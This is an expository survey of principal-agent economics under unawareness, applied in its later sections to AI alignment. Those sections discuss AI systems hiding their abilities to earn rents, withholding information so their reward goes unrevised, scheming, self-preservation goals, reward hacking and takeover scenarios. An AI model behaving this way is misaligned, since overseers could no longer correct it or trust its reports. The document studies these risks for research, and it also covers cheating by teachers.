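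Auster and Pavoni also consider a principal who can describe every possible action but is unsure which ones are available. Whatever she believes about availability, she always gains by filling gaps in her delegation set (the actions she permits), so she permits everything up to some limit. The agent could still try to raise that limit by keeping her in doubt about the actions near it, but he could not get her to accept a set with a gap in the middle. Their main result therefore requires that the principal be unaware of some actions, not just uncertain whether they are available.

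How likely this is depends on whether the owner can tell that options are missing. She can notice a gap and ask about it when the options differ mainly in size or price, but when they differ in kind, she may not know that there is anything between them, because the scale from 0 to 1 is the analyst's and not hers. For example, she may see a gas boiler and a heat pump with pipes deep under the garden and never think of combining a boiler with a small heat pump.

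The objection also has less force if the principal cannot use an option without the agent. Auster and Pavoni pointed out that their model can be read this way, with the agent making actions available instead of revealing them. For example, a builder may be the only person who can get a certain system from the manufacturer. If he doesn't offer it, the owner cannot put it on her list, even if she is sure it exists. She can still threaten to hire someone else, but the model leaves this out.

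### Letting the agent propose more later

An owner who expects to have missed something can add a clause to her list that lets the builder propose a better system if he finds one after opening up the walls. She doesn't have to describe what she has missed, and he needs her consent before installing what he proposes. In the second part of their paper, Auster and Pavoni asked whether such a clause helps the principal.

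Suppose the builder has revealed only system 1, so the owner has permitted the systems up to 0.5 and also 1. He discovers that the house needs 0.5, so he wants 0.7 and proposes it. She infers that the house needs something between 0.4 and 0.65, the range in which he would prefer 0.7 to both 0.5 and 1. She accepts because, over that range, 0.7 is better for her on average than what he would otherwise install, which would sometimes be 1.

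She is wrong here, because if she had refused, he would have installed 0.5, exactly what the house needs. An owner who knew every system would have realised that he makes a different proposal for each possible need, worked out from 0.7 that the house needs 0.5, and refused. The unaware owner can't reason like this because she has not thought of the other systems he might have proposed. But Auster and Pavoni found that her cruder reasoning helps her on average. She accepts many proposals that improve on the original list, and a better-informed principal would find it hard to commit to that. Auster and Pavoni assumed that she accepts every proposal she could reasonably accept. Under that assumption and the earlier condition about gaps, the clause never makes her worse off, provided it doesn't change what the builder reveals at the start.

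The clause changes what the builder reveals at the start. Without it, he had to tell her about most systems then or lose the use of them. Now he can hold back those in the middle until he needs them. In the first conversation he only wants to make the top of the list as high as possible, so he reveals system 1 and hides everything from 0.6 up to it. Later he can get approval for any system in the gap. The clause lowers her expected loss slightly, from 0.036 to 0.035, and lowers his from 0.007 to 0.003.

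She gains even this little only because there are no systems above 1. If the scale ran to 1.2, he could get her to permit 1.1 at the start, and her expected loss with the clause would be 0.038, which is more than if she refused all later proposals. For cases like this, with squared losses and equally likely states, Auster and Pavoni calculated that the clause helps the principal only if she already knows of an action whose distance from her ideal cap is at most about 1.21 times the agent's bias. With the longer scale, she would need to know of a system at 0.56 or higher. The clause is therefore least useful to principals who are unaware of the most actions, though they may be the most tempted to include it.

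### Unforeseen circumstances

The owner in these examples knows what her house might need but not what she could install. An investor may instead know every project her money could go into but not have thought of some of the circumstances in which it might be invested. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, studied an investor who is unaware of some possible states of the world and delegates to a financial expert, who decides which of those states to mention.

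Such an investor may permit too many projects. She has no reason to forbid a project that she thinks the expert would never choose, but he would choose some of those projects in circumstances she has not considered.

An invented example follows the structure of their model. States and projects both run from 0 to 1. The expert wants the project that matches the state, and the investor wants one 0.1 higher. The investor has thought only of states between 0.65 and 0.75, so she wants project 0.8. To get it, she forbids the projects between 0.5 and 0.8. She allows the rest, because in every state she has in mind the expert likes 0.8 at least as much as any of them. If the state turns out to be 0.2, the expert is free to choose project 0.2.

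If the agent told the principal about every state, she would instead forbid the projects below 0.2. Her expected loss would fall from 0.012 to 0.009, but his would rise from 0.0023 to 0.0027, so he keeps quiet.

Now suppose that she has already thought of the states from 0.4 to 1. She can imagine more ways for the expert to misuse his freedom, so she forbids the projects between 0.2 and 0.6. He loses 0.0053 as a result, more than he would lose under full awareness, so he tells her everything. Lei and Zhao found that, in general, the expert reveals every state to an investor who already knows a wide range of them, and only some or none to one who knows few. Investors who are less aware tend to delegate a larger set of projects, which gives the expert more reason not to inform them.

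The investor can change this by permitting only the projects that she expects the expert to use. If she has thought only of states between 0.65 and 0.75, she then permits only project 0.8. An expert who told her nothing would have to use that project in every state and would expect a loss of 0.173, so he tells her everything. In Lei and Zhao's model, this holds whenever the gap between the two parties' wishes is less than about 0.31. The investor therefore learns more under this rule than if she also permits projects because she sees no harm in them.

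### Contractors who volunteer bad news

A better-informed agent sometimes wants the principal to know about an unpleasant possibility, because otherwise her offer is too low. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, studied a buyer who has not thought of some of a contractor's possible costs. Unlike the principals above, she pays for what she gets. She offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a price, designed so that contractors with different costs choose different contracts, which economists call screening. Before she writes the menu, the contractor can tell her about costs she has missed.

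He doesn't have to disclose his own costs. He might say that some plots have buried old foundations, which make digging expensive, without claiming that hers does. As with the question about the driveway, he would only be raising a possibility, so he would not need proof.

Once the buyer has thought of old foundations, she must decide how likely they are and what this does to her other estimates. Francetich and Schipper assumed that she follows a rule that economists call reverse Bayesianism: when she becomes aware of a new possibility, the relative odds of the old ones stay the same. If she thought that costs of 1 and 2 per metre were equally likely, she must still think so after she learns that the cost could be 3. She might now give each of them a probability of 1/3, or give the new one 1/5 and the others 2/5 each. In symbols, if p is her old belief and p′ her new one, then

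p′(1)/p′(2) = p(1)/p(2).

The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. It can also fail if the news is evidence about the old possibilities. For example, a contractor chooses whether to mention old foundations, and his choice may reveal something about him. Francetich and Schipper therefore applied the rule only to the costs that the principal cannot rule out by considering which agents would want to disclose the new possibility.

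Suppose that she is buying a retaining wall and that, when she already has q metres, one more is worth 10 − q to her. Costs of 1, 2 and 3 per metre are equally likely, but she has thought only of 1 and 2. For a contractor with a cost of 2, she doesn't buy up to the point where the last metre is worth 2. A larger contract for him would tempt a contractor with a cost of 1 to take it, and she would have to pay that contractor more to stop him. She therefore stops where the last metre is worth

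2 + p(1)/p(2) = 3,

and offers 7 metres for 14. The contract meant for a cost of 1 is 9 metres for 16. A contractor with a cost of 3 would lose money on either, so he walks away.

If she hears about the cost of 3, she adds a third contract, 5 metres for 15. The other quantities stay at 7 and 9, because reverse Bayesianism leaves p(1)/p(2) unchanged. But she has to raise the prices to 19 and 21, or both of the cheaper contractors would take the new contract. The table also shows the opposite case, in which she at first knows about the costs of 2 and 3 but not 1.

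| | She has missed the cost of 3: nobody tells her | She has missed the cost of 3: someone does | She has missed the cost of 1: nobody tells her | She has missed the cost of 1: someone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of a contractor with cost 1 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Profit of a contractor with cost 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Profit of a contractor with cost 3 | no contract | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer's average gain | 21.7 | 25.8 | 25.3 | 25.8 |

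If the buyer has missed the high cost, all three contractors are willing to tell her. The one with a cost of 3 gets a contract he can accept. (He only breaks even here, but in the paper prices are whole numbers and costs are slightly below them, so he makes a small profit.) The other two have lower costs, and they earn more because they now look cheap by comparison. The buyer also gains, since she no longer loses the high-cost contractor.

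Francetich and Schipper found that a principal who is unaware that costs can be as low as 1 learns nothing from any contractor. A contractor with a cost of 1 earns 14 from a menu meant for less efficient firms, and he would earn 2 less if he revealed his cost. A contractor with a cost of 2 also stays silent, because he would look worse if the principal knew that costs could be that low.

Their result about high costs is weaker when there are more than three possible costs. Contractors with the newly revealed costs still want to warn the buyer, because otherwise she would offer no contract they could accept. But a low-cost contractor may worry that the buyer will conclude from a warning that his costs are high. She might then write a menu with no contract designed for him, leaving him with less than if he had said nothing. With three possible costs, this worry disappears once both sides think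 it through. The two higher-cost contractors are sure to warn her, so she cannot conclude from a warning that the cost is the highest possible. The lowest-cost contractor can see this, so he warns her too.

### When the agent has reason to speak up

The agent decides whether to speak by considering what the principal would do otherwise. If they said nothing, the contractor with high costs would get no work and the builder with a permitted list could install only plain systems, so both have something to gain by speaking. The contractor with low costs is already overpaid, and the builder with a forbidden list can install what he likes, so neither has a reason to speak. Auster's firm owner knew more than her manager, but she followed the same reasoning when she said nothing about a possible recall.

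An agent who has a reason to disclose some options may still not disclose them all. He leaves out any option that would displace one he likes better. The builder tells the owner about system 1 but not system 0.8, although she would much rather know about 0.8.

The builder who rushes the concrete has no reason to tell the principal about the shortcut, because his bonus already rewards it. A delegation set, or list of permitted methods, works only on choices that the principal can check. If nobody can see what he is doing, he can take the shortcut without her permission, so he still has no reason to mention it.

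In standard theory, the principal could learn from the agent's silence. If a seller can prove that a product is good and doesn't, buyers conclude that it isn't. Sellers whose products are slightly better than buyers assume then have a reason to provide proof, and in the end nearly all sellers do. But this works only if buyers know what the seller could have told them. Li and Schipper (2026), in *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions*, explain that a buyer who has never thought of some aspect of quality cannot draw conclusions when the seller doesn't mention it, and report that an experiment they ran supported this.

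A principal who is aware of her own unawareness can do a little better. Li and Schipper noted that bidders in an auction may realise that the seller has no incentive to disclose a property's defects, and conclude that anything they have missed is probably bad. They can then bid less, but each has to guess how much less, and the most optimistic bidder may win and still overpay.

A principal who suspects a gap might instead pay for the information. As Francetich and Schipper describe it, Fabian Herweg and Klaus Schmidt designed a procedure for buyers whose contractors may have noticed flaws in a project's design. It has two stages and a neutral arbitrator, and the buyer doesn't have to describe the possible flaws in advance. But everyone must be able to verify a flaw once it is revealed, and studies of real construction contracts show that the parties often disagree even then. Evan Piermont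 studied a procedure with several rounds. In each round, an expert decides whether to mention something new, and the principal can respond with a new contract. Both procedures have to be set up by the principal before the agent has a reason to stay silent.

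## The dispute over what agency models say about AI (2019 to 2026)

The agents in these models are people or firms, and since 2019 economists and AI researchers have argued about whether we can also learn anything about AI systems from them. A developer who gives a task to an AI system is in some ways like the homeowner, because she can't watch everything it does and it may find ways of doing the task that she hasn't thought of. But the system doesn't work for a wage, and the developer helps shape its goals, which a homeowner can't do with a builder.

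### A reward function as an incomplete contract

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the designer writes a reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every situation. A learning algorithm then produces behaviour that earns a high total reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that a reward function is like an incomplete contract. The designer can get the values right for the situations she has thought of, but she can't think of them all. Economists and lawyers had identified several reasons for gaps in contracts, and each has a counterpart in AI.

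| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of everything | The designer cannot think of everything, so the system causes harmful side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Design and engineering are costly |
| A court could not verify the term | Nobody knows how to train a system to follow it |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
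| A court can settle the matter later | Some third party can settle the matter later |
| A party keeps quiet for strategic reasons | The designer withholds information from the system, or the system acts to preserve its current reward |

In this comparison, the reward takes the place of payment. A human agent keeps to a contract because a court may award damages or people may refuse to deal with him again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought such penalties would be hard to apply to an AI system. Enforcement therefore depends on the learning algorithm, and works only for terms that someone knows how to train the system to follow.

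Gap-filling is harder to replace. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across an empty room, and somebody later puts a vase in its path. The reward function has no penalty for breaking vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention vases, because her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called these consequences implied terms, which law and custom add to a contract. The designer can't simply list them, because they vary with the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build systems that can predict what a community would condemn and weigh that against the reward.

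With such a system, the designer's unawareness would matter much less, because the system would account for the vase even if she did not think of it. Similarly, a builder who is ashamed of cracked walls needs no contract clause about wet concrete. But the system must treat predicted disapproval as a reason to hold back, since it could otherwise use the prediction to avoid getting caught.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were more tentative about AI systems that act strategically to keep their current goals. Such a system might withhold information that would lead its designer to rewrite the reward function. A person who would lose from a change to a contract has to be paid to accept it, and designers might similarly have to compensate a strategic AI system.

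### Are smarter agents more dangerous?

In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two ways AI could gradually go wrong. In one, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, and these goals diverge from what people really want. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence, and people eventually lose control of them.

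The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), that research on agency does not support such fears. He argued that more capable AI systems may earn larger rents, but that rents and other losses plausibly grow in proportion to the value of the work, so people would still gain overall. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including noisy measures of results and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most models already assume a perfectly rational agent, and the rents are modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a 12-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable ones. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has the burden of arguing for it.

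Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) that advisers have often deposed child monarchs. Richard III took the throne from Edward V of England while serving as his protector, and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that economists overlook such betrayals because they study settings in which institutions are strong enough to punish them. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on whether institutions could also punish powerful AI systems. Armstrong's examples show that agency relationships can fail catastrophically, but not that cleverer agents make this more likely. One reader pointed out that to test this, we would need to know whether advisers depose children more often than they depose adults.

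Hanson's point about perfectly rational agents has another weakness. As Christiano noted, the same models assume a perfectly rational principal. She knows every action the agent could take and can always decline to hire him, so she never expects to lose by delegating. Such a model can't show that a cleverer agent leaves her worse off than no agent at all, because its assumptions rule that out. In Zhao's 2008 model, the principal can miss an action and may then lose heavily, as the employer in the sales example did.

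Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario requires unusually high rents. He said that it does not, since ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich and influential. People might become richer too, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future, and they could end up worse off in absolute terms if a conflict followed. Carlier and Davidson compared this to an employee who buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer, whose loss, though terrible, is not an agency rent.

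Christiano also answered the example of the child monarch, arguing that the child suffers when a neighbouring king acquires much smarter advisers, because the child must then rely more heavily on their own advisers to keep up. Hanson's comparison leaves out this kind of competition. Hanson thought Christiano's original essay was plainly about agency failures and not just relative wealth, and Carlier and Davidson accepted this as a reasonable reading.

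The size of the rents still matters to Christiano's scenario, because AI systems would get rich from them. Carlier and Davidson expected rents to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and to fall if AI systems compete, since copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker. But copies may also coordinate easily, which Hanson lists among the things that make agents harder to manage. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that AI agents would inevitably earn rents, but weakened this to "could" after a reader pointed out that agents earn no rents in some standard models. An AI system with no assets to lose could still earn rents, like the builder who could not pay a fine, provided there is something it wants to earn.

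### Accidents that nobody foresaw

Carlier and Davidson then turned to an older scenario, which they associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any person and pursues a simple goal in a way its designers did not intend. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine develops a catalyst that does this quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

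The designers in this story are unaware of an action that the system can take. They may not realise that the system is capable of it, or that the action would satisfy the goal they set. Carlier and Davidson pointed out that nearly all agency models assume a principal who knows every possible action. The modest rents in those models are therefore not evidence against accidents caused by unforeseen actions.

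One could add the missing action to a model, but Carlier and Davidson doubted that this would teach us much. They gave three reasons:

1. The results follow almost directly from the assumptions. If a principal rewards an outcome and has not thought of a harmful way to achieve it, she may end up rewarding the harm. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that this conclusion is so immediate that it may explain why economists have paid the subject little attention.
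2. The main uncertainty is whether designers will in fact overlook a catastrophic action. A model that assumes they do cannot settle this. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks that simple terms in the objective would prevent harmful actions, but no agency model could tell him whether his terms covered everything.
3. Nobody knows what actions a superintelligent system might take, so anyone who writes such a model has to guess.

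Carlier and Davidson also had more general doubts. Economists rarely study principals who are less capable than their agents. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, the two had found only two papers that did, one of which was Zhao's. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that such models are certainly possible but that economists have usually asked questions that call for a limited agent. For example, economists study customers who misunderstand a firm's contract. A small change in an agency model's assumptions can also reverse its result, so a conclusion about salespeople may not hold for AI.

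Carlier and Davidson worried less about enforcement. They argued that people who could not enforce contracts with AI systems would soon notice and stop using the systems. This assumes that people would notice before the damage was serious, and Hanson and his critics disagree partly about whether they would.

The three reasons did not persuade Hanson. He replied that real employers overlook things all the time, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it explained a large part of real agency problems. In his view, critics must either argue that AI involves unawareness of a very different type or scale, or accept that models of unawareness would be a useful contribution and build some. He saw no problem with conclusions that follow directly, since the same is true of supply and demand, which is a very useful model. One of the two authors answered that a sudden and massive gap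 in intelligence would produce unawareness on a different scale, and conceded that other economists might have disagreed with the ones they had asked.

### Do the results follow trivially?

Garrett's remark fits the simplest case of Zhao's model, in which the worker knows a trick and his employer doesn't. It does not fit most of the later work, where the results aren't obvious. Auster and Pavoni, for instance, found that an expert will tell a client about the most extreme options and hide the ones in the middle. Francetich and Schipper found that a buyer will hear about high costs he has overlooked, but not about low ones.

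Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, obtained one result of each kind from the same model. Their principal learns what an agent can do by watching him work, and never suspects that he may be misleading her. For example, a software developer might hide a quicker way of working, or a salesperson might sell less than he could so that selling looks harder than it is. The principal then writes the contract that would be best if she had seen everything he can do.

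Suppose a job is worth 100 to the principal and costs the agent 25. He can also do it less thoroughly, with a lower chance of success and a proportionally lower cost. If she knew these costs, she would pay him just enough to cover his cost and keep 75. But if she can't check his effort, he can behave as though the job costs him 100, so that she pays him 100. He then keeps 75 and she gets nothing. Garrett might fairly call this result immediate.

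The answer is much harder to guess if the principal can check the agent's effort, because he can then exaggerate his costs only by actually wasting effort. Deng and Li showed that his best plan is to look efficient when she wants about a 37 per cent chance of success, and increasingly wasteful as she asks for a higher chance. She has to offer him about 72 per cent of the value to get the job done in full. Each ends up with 75/2.718, or 27.6, and the remaining 19.8 is lost in wasted effort.

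In general, the agent can secure at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the largest surplus the two could produce, but the principal's share can be arbitrarily small. If the agent's most productive action yields at most L times as much as the least productive (apart from doing nothing), the principal's guaranteed share is roughly proportional to 1/log L.

This is the kind of model that Carlier and Davidson hoped for when they said that new work could estimate the rents of AI agents. The model suggests that a system could collect large rents by hiding its abilities from a developer who judges it by past performance. But it doesn't cover accidents, because the agent always delivers the results that the principal expects, so she never loses money by hiring him. On accidents, Garrett is still right that the catastrophe follows once we assume that the designers have missed a catastrophic action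 and that the system prefers it.

The model also supports the complaint about brittleness, because the principal gets either 27.6 or nothing, depending on whether she can check the agent's effort. The complaint that economists ignore weak principals is less true than it was in 2020, but the principals in the newer models are weak only in being unaware of some options. They reason perfectly about the options they have in mind, whereas a person supervising a superintelligent system might also fail to follow its reasoning about options that both of them know.

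### Which actions will the principal miss?

None of these models predicts what a principal will initially overlook, because the modeller decides what she is aware of. The second of Carlier and Davidson's reasons therefore still holds. Some models, such as Auster and Pavoni's, do predict which gaps in her awareness will remain after a better-informed agent has had a chance to fill them.

These predictions apply to AI only if the system knows what its developer has missed and chooses what to report, which is hard to check. The law often requires human agents to tell their principals facts that matter to the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers extending such a duty to AI systems, but points out that researchers don't yet know how to determine what a system "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

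The third reason, that any list of a superintelligent system's actions is speculative, does not apply to Carroll's share contracts, because his principal doesn't need such a list. The result that no other fixed contract gives her a better guarantee is not trivial either. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, needed a new method of proof to show that linear contracts are also best for a principal who only partly knows how effort on several tasks affects the measured results.

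But Carroll's principal still has to speculate in another way, because she must know how bad the results could be. In the earlier project with an output of 100, not hiring guarantees her more than hiring does if an unlisted action could lose her more than 56.25. If the possible loss is catastrophic, the theory implies that she should not delegate unless something other than the contract prevents the harm.

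A principal may ignore this advice if other people would bear most of the loss. Suppose the worst action would impose a loss of 1,000 on society but only 50 on the principal. She can still guarantee herself about 2.5 by hiring, so she hires. Carlier and Davidson raised this possibility in a footnote about principals who know an AI system might do something catastrophic but can't say what. In a war or a competitive race, they suggested, such a principal might gain on average by delegating even though humanity as a whole would lose. They thought public economics, which studies harm to third parties, would suit this problem better than agency theory.

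### Who is the agent, and what does it want?

More recent papers apply agency theory directly to AI systems, but they differ on who the agent is. In some, the agent is the company that provides the system. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies customers who can't see which model a provider has used for their task. If they can afford an inspection that reveals the model, the moral hazard disappears. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) points out that many customers pay by the token, a short piece of text, which rewards unnecessarily long answers. Contract theory applies to these cases with little adjustment because a company wants money. The problem of unawareness also applies, since a customer who inspects the model may not have thought about the provider making answers longer than necessary.

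Other papers treat the AI system itself as an agent with its own aims. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) considered a language model that divides a task among several others. The supervising model can process only a limited amount of text, so it lacks some of the information the others have. It also can't interpret their internal calculations and may not have access to their reasoning. If their goals also differ from its own, it faces the same principal-agent problem as an employer.

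Rauba and colleagues used this to reinterpret scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with its instructions. If a system is already working against its principal and hiding it, they call this moral hazard. If it behaves well until people trust it and acts on its real goals later, they call this adverse selection, the economist's term for an agent who hides what type he is before signing a contract. They hoped that methods designed for human agents would help with both.

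They acknowledged that it's unclear what a contract with an AI system would be, and suggested treating the system's public release as the signing. Their main example is a standard hidden-action problem, in which a mine owner offers a worker a $100 bonus for finding plenty of gold. The owner knows every action the worker could take, so none can surprise her, and she knows that he wants money. It's unclear what would replace the $100 for a language model. Carlier and Davidson had suggested computing power, but that works only if the system has a use for it.

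Some of the methods on their list may also be risky for a principal who has missed an action. For example, Dai and Toikka's result about teams rules out tournaments, in which agents compete for a prize.

A third group of papers does not give the AI system ordinary self-interest. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a client who relies on a wealth manager, who in turn relies on an AI system. The system has no wishes and only carries out the manager's specification. Testing can find any errors it makes in carrying out the specification, but not anything the manager forgot to include. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers personal assistants that recommend more expensive products to users who seem wealthy, even when the user has asked them not to. It examines whether agency theory still applies, without assuming that the assistant has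 intentions or a utility function. The part about incentives does not apply, because a bonus can't influence something that wants nothing. Unawareness still matters, since the user may never have thought that personal details could affect the prices she sees.

Economists have also studied principals who don't know an AI system's objectives. Classic models of delegation assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for AI. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), an AI adviser's goal is either to help or to hurt the designer, who limits the damage by restricting the adviser's information and its freedom to decide. The principal in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) doesn't know how the agent expects the world to work, and finds out by offering different contracts. But she starts with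 a finite list of possibilities, so she is uncertain rather than unaware.

### Paying an agent and shaping its goals

An employer takes a worker's wishes as given and pays him to act against some of them, whereas an AI developer can try to change the system's goals. In the discussion of Carlier and Davidson's article, one reader argued that this makes enforcement easy, because the "contract" is the system's own motivation. A co-author replied that economists would represent those goals as the agent's utility function, not as a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison is therefore looser than it first appears.

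A system in training can't refuse the job, so there is no participation constraint. The developer also gives up nothing when she rewards the system, whereas Carroll's principal loses every unit she pays the agent. If the developer could measure everything she cares about, she could set the reward equal to the full value of the result and still keep the result. She wouldn't have to choose how much to share, but she would still need a measure that leaves out nothing important.

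Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, modelled this kind of influence on a language model. A provider chooses a reward r for each possible response y, and the language model then maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If ρ₀(y) is the original probability of a response and β is the strength of the penalty, the new probability is proportional to

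ρ₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

In their example, a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the provider uses these values as rewards, with β equal to 1, the neutral answer appears only 23 per cent of the time. If the provider exaggerates them to 0 and 3, it appears 69 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues proved that the best policy is to give the maximum reward to every response that is better than the average the user will end up with, and zero to every worse one.

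The maximum is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward for a bad response. It also gives some protection against responses the provider has never thought of. Suppose the model originally gives a certain nonsensical answer one time in a thousand, and the provider's measure mistakenly scores it at 12. Without a maximum, the model would give that answer about 98 per cent of the time. With a maximum of 3, it would do so about 0.7 per cent of the time. The model's original behaviour works like a default action, and a weak reward keeps the model close to it. Holmström and Milgrom recommended weak incentives for a similar reason, but the employer in their model had to know what she was guarding against.

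This protection depends on how the model originally behaved. If it already gave the bad answer 20 per cent of the time, a maximum of 3 would not help much, because the bad answer would earn the same reward as the good ones. The formula also assumes that the model responds exactly as the provider calculates. Rauba and colleagues doubt that training gives developers this much control, and argue that reward signals have not stopped models from acquiring goals such as self-preservation. A developer who wanted to reward such a system for cooperating would first have to identify its goals.

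## Do incentive designers miss actions? Evidence from workers, experiments and AI agents

As Carlier and Davidson pointed out, a model that assumes a principal has missed an action can't show whether real designers miss actions, so we need evidence. There is plenty of evidence that agents take actions their principals dislike, but much less that the principals had not thought of those actions.

### Three explanations for an unwelcome action

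When an agent does something that the principal did not want, there are three possibilities:

- She had never thought of it.
- She had thought of it but judged it unlikely.
- She had expected it and put up with it, because preventing it would have cost too much.

An incentive designer is unaware of an action only if she fails to foresee it, so a loss she expects and tolerates is not evidence of unawareness. For example, a shopkeeper who keeps her goods on open shelves loses some to thieves every month, but she expects this and accepts it because locking everything up would drive away more customers.

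We can't infer unawareness from a contract that fails to prevent an action. In the sales example, an employer who had never thought of manipulation and one who gave it a 10 per cent chance would both offer a bonus of 3.33.

The principal's reaction to news is more informative. By Li's test, merely mentioning the action gives an unaware principal information, so she may change the contract before any agent has taken the action. A principal who knew of the action but thought it unlikely changes the contract when she learns that it is common. One who tolerates the action changes the contract only if she loses more from it than she expected. The test is imperfect, because a principal who already knew of the action may take the mention as a hint that somebody has seen it happen.

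Records from before the event also help show whether the principal foresaw the action. If she had a rule or safeguard against it, somebody must have thought of it. The lack of a record proves less, since people don't write down everything they consider.

The answer also depends on how specifically we describe the action. Every employer knows that staff may cheat, but she foresees almost none of their actions in full detail. A useful description is specific enough that she could do something about the action. A school official who thinks "teachers may change the answers" can have somebody else collect the answer sheets. One who thinks only "teachers may game the test somehow" is aware of her unawareness, but doesn't know which safeguard to add.

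### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

In the 1990s, pupils in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test every May. School staff then "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. In 1996 the district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. If results did not improve, it could close the school and dismiss its staff. It also began to hold back pupils in some grades if they scored too low.

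Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated, for instance by changing pupils' answers. They searched for two signs of cheating in pupils' answers to every test question from 1993 to 2000, for more than 40,000 classes.

One sign was a large gain in scores that disappeared the next year, since pupils keep what they have learned but not what someone has filled in for them. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

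(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

If a class ranks 0.95 this year and its pupils fall to 0.10 the next, the class gets 1.71. If the pupils stay at 0.95, perhaps because they had an excellent teacher, it gets only about 0.9.

The other sign was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils in a class giving identical answers to the same run of questions, or getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

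Suspicious answers and unusual swings in scores can each occur by chance. In most classes the two were almost unrelated, but among classes with the most suspicious answers, the proportion with unusual swings rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt calculated how many classes would have shown both signs if the weak relationship in ordinary classes had held everywhere, and attributed the excess to cheating. Depending on the cutoff they used, they estimated that somebody had cheated on at least one of the four tests in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classes each year.

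The true figure is probably higher, because when they themselves altered six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method detected the cheating less than 60 per cent of the time. When they simulated a good teacher who produced similar gains honestly, the method flagged the class only 2 per cent of the time.

In 2002 the district let them retest more than 100 classes under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the original test. The table shows the gains in reading since the previous year.

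| Classes | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected classes lost more than half of their gain, while those with apparently good teachers kept all of theirs.

Cheating also responded to incentives. In classes whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, the two reforms raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, from a base of about 1.1 per cent. In classes with strong earlier results, cheating hardly changed. Cheating was also rarer in rooms that combined two grades, where a teacher would have had to alter two tests with different answers.

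The district seems to have had some warning of this action before it raised the stakes, although Levitt's account suggests unawareness. He said that neither side in the debate over high-stakes tests had worried about outright cheating, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. But Jacob and Levitt mention in a footnote that an investigation in the mid-1980s had covered 23 Chicago schools suspected of cheating, some of them because of tips to the district's own research office. On a second test under closer supervision, these schools did much worse than comparison schools.

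So some people in the district had thought of this action ten years before the reforms. The reforms came with a new chief executive, so the people who designed them may not have been among those who had. The models treat the principal as one person who is either aware of an action or not, but in a large organisation one office may have a file on an action that people in another have never considered.

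It is less likely that officials tolerated the cheating. The district used the retests to discipline teachers and principals, and Jacob and Levitt thought that safeguards like those for college admission tests would greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. The best guess is that officials knew teachers could cheat but thought it too rare to guard against. The test data can't confirm this, because the answer sheets would look the same if officials had never thought of teachers cheating.

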